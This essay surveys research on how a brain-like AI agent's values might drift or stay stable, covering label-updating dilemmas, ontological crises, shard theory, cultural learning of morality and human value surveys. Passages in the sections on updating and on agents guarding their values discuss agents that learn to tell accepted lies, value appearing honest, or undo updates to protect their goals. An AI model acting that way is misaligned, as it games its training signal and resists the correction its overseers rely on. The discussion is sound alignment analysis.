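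Predicting a change is different from endorsing it. A smoker may know exactly how addiction will change her and still not want it to, while someone else may welcome a moral change they could not have foreseen.

### Keep updating or stop

Byrnes described two related dilemmas in 2026. The first, which he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", is about how long an agent should keep learning from its labels.

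Suppose developers want an agent to value telling the truth. They give its evaluator a label of 10 whenever people accept what the agent tells them, and at first people accept only true statements. The inputs "true" and "accepted" are both active for each accepted statement, so the learning rule from the spider example gives each a weight of 5. Then the agent becomes clever enough to tell a lie that people accept, and the evaluator again receives a label of 10.

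| | Weights (true, accepted) | A truth that nobody accepts | A lie that everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates stop before the first successful lie | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Updates continue | (0, 10) | 0 | 10 |

If the updates continue, the agent's values come to match the labels, including their flaw. Stopping early preserves some value for an unpopular truth, but the weights then stay attached to particular inputs while the world model keeps changing what those inputs represent. If the "true" input gradually came to respond to official documents instead, the frozen weights would give the full 10 to an official lie that everyone accepts.

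The neurons that respond to a given place, sound or smell can change over time even when the animal's behaviour doesn't, which neuroscientists call *representational drift*. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) lists reports of it from the hippocampus and several parts of the cortex. The researchers also trained artificial networks on one task after another, using different methods to protect old skills. When a method protected only the network's answers, its internal representations drifted moderately. Strongly restricting changes to important connections almost stopped the drift, but it also limited what the network could learn later. These networks classified images and did simple cognitive tasks, so they had no values that could drift. Still, the result suggests that keeping an evaluator's inputs fixed would make the agent worse at learning.

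Brains evidently cope with representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) proposes that the drift may come from the processes that actively maintain old skills. If so, an evaluator would have to keep relearning to go on valuing the same thing. Relearning would require a reliable label, which abstract values often lack.

The second dilemma is whether developers should lock in values such as "torture is bad". If they don't, they can't work out what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral growth, and the agent may break when the concepts behind those values no longer fit the world. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. He says he kept rejecting an approach because of one side of the dilemma, then its replacement because of the other.

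He now leans towards letting the updates continue and leaving the agent's values mostly open, largely because human societies already live that way. He hopes the agent would use its foresight to protect what matters to it. He would also have it work on AI safety early, before new technology had transformed the world, though he admits that thinking hard about philosophy could upset its concepts anyway.

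The comparison with human societies is only mildly reassuring. When one person's values drift, others of similar ability can usually argue with that person or stop them, but they may be unable to do either with a very powerful agent. One of Byrnes's readers suggested a compromise in which the agent predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead and refuses any series that would end in torture. The reader added that the agent must not use the same method to protect an arbitrary concept it started with.

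### Asking one's own reactions again

Suppose a court could erase a prisoner's memories instead of locking him up. The reader has no stored opinion about this, so she pictures the man failing to recognise his daughter and feels dread. Then she pictures him free at thirty instead of fifty and feels relief. She goes back and forth for a while before deciding what she thinks.

Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that people consult their innate reactions whenever they apply a word like "flourishing" or "helpfulness" to a strange case. Such words largely mean "good", much as people call the same behaviour "firm" if they approve of it and "obstinate" if they don't. Asking whether a new way of life counts as human flourishing therefore amounts to asking how one feels about it on reflection. The concept seems to extend well to new cases only because people consult those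 reactions afresh each time.

Developers might instead find the concept of human flourishing inside an AI's world model, mark it as highly desirable, and give the AI no social instincts. When a new case fitted some parts of the concept and not others, the AI would have nothing else to guide its judgement. Byrnes's example is helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist by talking him out of his faith, which is helpful in one sense and not in another. He suggests the AI might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that start with no value, and so become indifferent.

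This is a good reason to distrust people's confidence that a concept like flourishing would extend well in a machine. Byrnes points out that it applies less clearly to a brain-like agent that has social reactions. The reader's reactions are also not a fixed standard. In Byrnes's theory, they reach her through visceral predictors that learned from her particular life, so another person with the same instincts could consult their own reactions to the memory-erasing court and reach a different answer.

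Millidge, who argued that empathy is a by-product of learning, doubts that people and AIs differ in this way. He replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about strange cases, using moral intuitions learned from human writing and later training. Byrnes had already argued that such cases aren't unfamiliar to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He said a truly unfamiliar case would be more like an ancient Egyptian encountering today's world. Millidge answered that people may not handle such cases well either, since an ancient Egyptian would be appalled that we don't worship Ra properly. Months later, Byrnes wrote that he might have been thinking about this part of the argument somewhat wrongly.

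### Values from culture

Millidge thinks much of morality comes from culture, which people learn with their world models. Culture reflects human instincts, but it also contains rules that let selfish people cooperate, and the results of centuries of argument. His best example is the utilitarian idea that all suffering matters equally, wherever it occurs. Hardly anyone felt this before the eighteenth century, but some people now feel it viscerally because thinking about it so much has changed their value functions. If he is right, an agent could extend its values by reasoning much as people have, and knowing what it had read would help to predict the result. He would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen person.

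In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he gives five reasons to expect an AI's judgement of outcomes to hold up in new situations better than its ability to bring them about:

1. A reward model is often only a small addition to a large language model, so judging seems to be the easy part.
2. An agent that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine, whereas uncertainty about how to act is harder to handle.
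3. Checking is generally easier than producing, as with mathematical proofs.
4. People's problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it, and rarely from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
5. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, writes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that training on a vast amount of human writing plausibly gives AIs many human-like concepts early on. An agent with a good concept of honesty could at least attach value to it.

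The third and fifth reasons seem sound for simple outcomes. The first is weaker, because the small addition relies on everything the large model has learned, including the biases that Christian and colleagues traced to it. The second would make an agent cautious, but it might be too cautious to act in a world full of unfamiliar things. The fourth seems to conflict with history, since slave owners did mistake a terrible situation for an acceptable one. Millidge warns that a reward model may fail when a more capable system optimises against it, and over-optimisation experiments confirm this. He also says he doesn't fully understand how to put values into the part of an agent that acts from habit rather than by planning.

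*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues the opposite. Training favours simple solutions, and a simple way of acting intelligently tends to work everywhere. The essay argues that this preference for simplicity does less to make an agent act in line with human values. Even an agent that understood honesty perfectly could find that looking honest earned the same reward as being honest, so the essay doesn't attribute the problem to confusion about what the trainers want.

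Byrnes replied to Millidge that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to. An agent without such drives could learn everything about a culture without adopting any of it. He also thinks utilitarian compassion draws on ordinary compassion. In 2025, he considered language models "basically fine", mainly because they learned by imitating people. He expected later systems to rely much more on reinforcement learning, and eventually not to imitate people at all.

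### Agents that guard their values

Shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope developed in 2022, gives another reason to expect stability. It holds that rewards leave a learner with many separate habits of valuing, called *shards*, rather than simply making it want reward. Each shard influences decisions in certain situations. For example, a child who enjoyed her grandmother's visits comes to care about her grandmother, not about the pleasure signal in her own brain. Once an agent understands how its values form, its shards can influence what it learns next. Turner's essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes an AI that comes to value diamonds during training and later becomes able to manage its own value drift.

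An agent can try to keep its values from changing. Byrnes, for example, avoids cigarettes so that he never starts to want them, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AI could go further by changing its own learning rate, or by inspecting each update and undoing the ones it disliked. Byrnes thinks that agents with plans for the distant future will want to protect their goals by default. But he doesn't think this is inevitable, because people often welcome the way their desires change with age.

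A brain-like agent might hesitate to become more intelligent. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would have the same reasons as people to fear more capable systems, including those its own self-improvement would produce. This hesitation could slow drift in an agent that chooses its upgrades, but a brain-like agent also changes just by learning about the world.

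When an agent protects its own values, they become more stable but not better. If a clever agent learns to value appearing honest before it learns to value being honest, it may protect the wrong value. Byrnes expects this order because people react immediately to whether the agent appears honest. Values locked in this way also depend on the order of early lessons and perhaps on chance, which makes them harder to predict from the reward function. Armstrong raised a related worry in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. If an agent revises its morality until the morality meets its own standards, it can end up with any of many different moralities, not all of them nice.

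An agent may have no wish to keep some of its values. One of Byrnes's readers imagined walking to work through a passage that smells terrible. He would happily wear a mask, because he dislikes the smell only while he smells it and doesn't want to go on disliking it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 2* made the same point about disgust at picking up insects, which someone might gladly lose if it interfered with other goals. An aversion to murder is less likely to be removed because many other concerns support it, such as not wanting people to suffer. If an agent's honesty is only a reflex, like disgust, the agent may remove it without seeing any loss. This makes shard theory's prediction more specific, since the values most likely to last are those that other values support.

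### Unfamiliar cases become familiar

An agent that can act usually finds out when it has overvalued something, and if it never stops learning, it can keep doing so all its life. With a learning rate of 0.25, a mistaken value of 8 falls to 0.8 after eight tries that bring no reward. On this argument, a brain-like agent is out of distribution only briefly each time it meets something new. We could then predict its values from its reward function without knowing how it made its first guesses.

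The argument has several exceptions:

- The first mistake may be irreversible. An agent that wrongly approves of releasing a virus can't learn from eight attempts.
- No label may arrive. The reader never serves the defendant's sentence, and in a phobia the alarm itself counts as confirmation.
- The agent may avoid the situation on purpose, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes.
- The label may be wrong. The agent then learns what the reward function scores highly, which may not be what its designers wanted.

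An inventive agent may also create new situations faster than it can learn from them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes treats open-ended autonomous learning as itself a source of severe safety problems. The argument that values will extend predictably is strongest for choices that are small, frequent and reversible, and few of the decisions that worry safety researchers meet all three conditions.

### When the concepts break

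An agent's world model can also change so much that its goal no longer refers to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things that a world model contains. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't contain atoms, it has to work out what its goal means in the new model.

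De Blanc proposed translating the goal from the old model to the new one. He looked for the translation that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. If $\phi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that state $s$ in the new model corresponds to state $s'$ in the old one, the new values are

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and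 every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

But with the same numbers, an agent that had wanted to stand on the old third square would value the new fourth square at 1 and the middle square at about 0.5. The old goal doesn't determine whether that is right. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and asked how people solve the problem.

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that people mostly don't solve the problem of translating their values into a new model of the world. He imagined a robot that collects spare change until a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. The robot crashes because its goal is defined in terms of coins and the new model contains only particles. People who learn physics keep their old model of themselves, other people and ordinary matter, and add some physics for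 special purposes, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Dai doubts that this will still work if people can one day copy or merge their minds, and he allows that there may be no good translation.

The LessWrong entry *Ontological crisis* offers a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example. Dai considers it a mild case at most, because a world without God still contains the believer, other people and matter. One of his readers described a crisis that sounds worse. After concluding that the universe has no meaning, he was depressed for about two weeks and saw no point in existing. He recovered when he decided that he cares about things because he is built to care, and says he now loves life. This is one forum user's account, but it fits Byrnes's view, because losing a belief would leave the innate reactions in place.

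A brain-like agent's values would be similarly anchored, because its reward function would keep responding to faces or voices whatever the agent came to believe about physics. But the reward for believing that distant aliens are happy depends on a learned concept of happiness, so the most abstract values would be the most vulnerable to drift.

### What happens to people's values

Adults' values are fairly stable. Researchers usually test this by asking the same people, years apart, how important things like tradition, security and helping others are to them. In 2016, Taciano Milfont and colleagues reported that, among nearly 4,000 New Zealanders followed for three years, those who gave a value more importance than other people did mostly continued to do so. In 2020, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey analysed repeated surveys of Americans and found that, on most questions, people's answers varied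 around a settled position instead of changing for good. Questions about gay rights were among the exceptions.

Twin studies come closest to testing how much innate signals determine values, because identical twins start with nearly the same genes. In 1990, Niels Waller and colleagues compared twins raised together with twins raised apart, and attributed about half the variation in religious interests and attitudes to genes. Byrnes notes that identical twins have about equally similar personalities whether they grow up together or apart, as long as they grow up in the same country.

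Half the variation implies a correlation of about 0.5 between identical twins raised apart, so knowing one twin's score reduces the typical error in guessing the other's by only about 13 percent. The figure also describes differences within a society. Genes may affect how devout someone is, but whether she is Catholic or Hindu depends mostly on where she grew up.

The effect of upbringing can fade too. Peter Hatemi and colleagues found in 2009 that genes explained little of the variation in political attitudes until early adulthood, when they began to have a substantial influence in people who had left home. This would make sense if parents supply many of a child's early labels and innate temperament matters more once those labels stop.

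Values can change a lot between generations, far too fast for genes to be the cause. In Gallup's polls, 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent did in 2021. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 70 percent in 2021. In a 2012 analysis, Dawn Baunach found that much of the early rise in support for same-sex marriage came from people changing their minds, not from younger people replacing older ones. Whether this was drift depends on which values one starts from. Many people in 1958 would have rejected the change, yet some of them already held principles of fairness that supported it.

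Human stability may also depend on other people. In his 2026 essay, Byrnes argues with himself about whether honesty survives without any chance of getting caught. His pessimistic side says people become unstable when they are isolated or have unchecked power. His optimistic side mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist also worries that an agent that wants universal bliss but respects social norms could slowly shift those norms until they permitted it. The optimist replies that an agent with foresight would notice what it was doing and object. Byrnes concludes that decency can survive extreme differences in power, but only in some kinds of mind. Surveys of ordinary adults can't test this, because hardly any of them have such power.

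### Few simulations

Researchers have hardly begun to test these ideas in artificial agents. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review of agents that keep learning, found no study of a single agent that maintains and revises the balance between its objectives throughout its life. *Homeostatic Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a related design, an agent with needs to satisfy. When one of those needs unexpectedly goes unmet, the agent looks for whatever is unusual in its surroundings and learns that this feature matters. Testing this agent could show how fixed needs attach to new things, though it has nothing like a social instinct.

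Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated child kept its values after the caregiver left because its reward model had stopped learning. Stopping learning is one side of Byrnes's updating dilemma, and in this simulation the meaning of a green square never changed.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of language-model characters, each with values taken from an international survey. By the strict measure, only 1.9 percent of the characters played by GPT-4o drifted over many conversations from the positions they took in the first two. But across models, the characters ended up closer than their assigned profiles to "survival" values, which put security ahead of self-expression. Since they drifted so little after the first two conversations, much of this shift probably happened near the start. The researchers don't claim that the simulation reproduces how human values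 change. The characters also had no rewards of their own to learn from, so their stability is weak evidence about whether a brain-like agent's values would drift.

### Where the predictions differ

Suppose developers raised two brain-like agents on the same books and among the same people, but gave only one of them social rewards. Byrnes would expect the agent without social rewards to understand kindness and to act kindly when that was useful, without caring about anyone. Millidge would expect the shared culture to shape more of both agents' values, though he thinks researchers still have to work out how to make an agent feel a morality it has learned in words.

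Suppose two agents had identical rewards but learned their early lessons in opposite orders. If updates continue, their values should converge as each gets more labels. Shard theory predicts that the difference could last, and could even become permanent once each agent understood its own learning well enough to avoid whatever would change its values. Byrnes accepts that this can happen, so he and Turner disagree less about the mechanism than about how often an agent would acquire good values before it started protecting them.

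Byrnes and Millidge also disagree about an agent that has human concepts but no human reactions. Byrnes predicts that it will make surprisingly blatant mistakes once its understanding has moved far beyond ours, while Millidge expects its judgement to hold up at least as well as its ability to act. This is hard to test on today's language models because their training data already includes how people feel about almost any case a researcher could think of.
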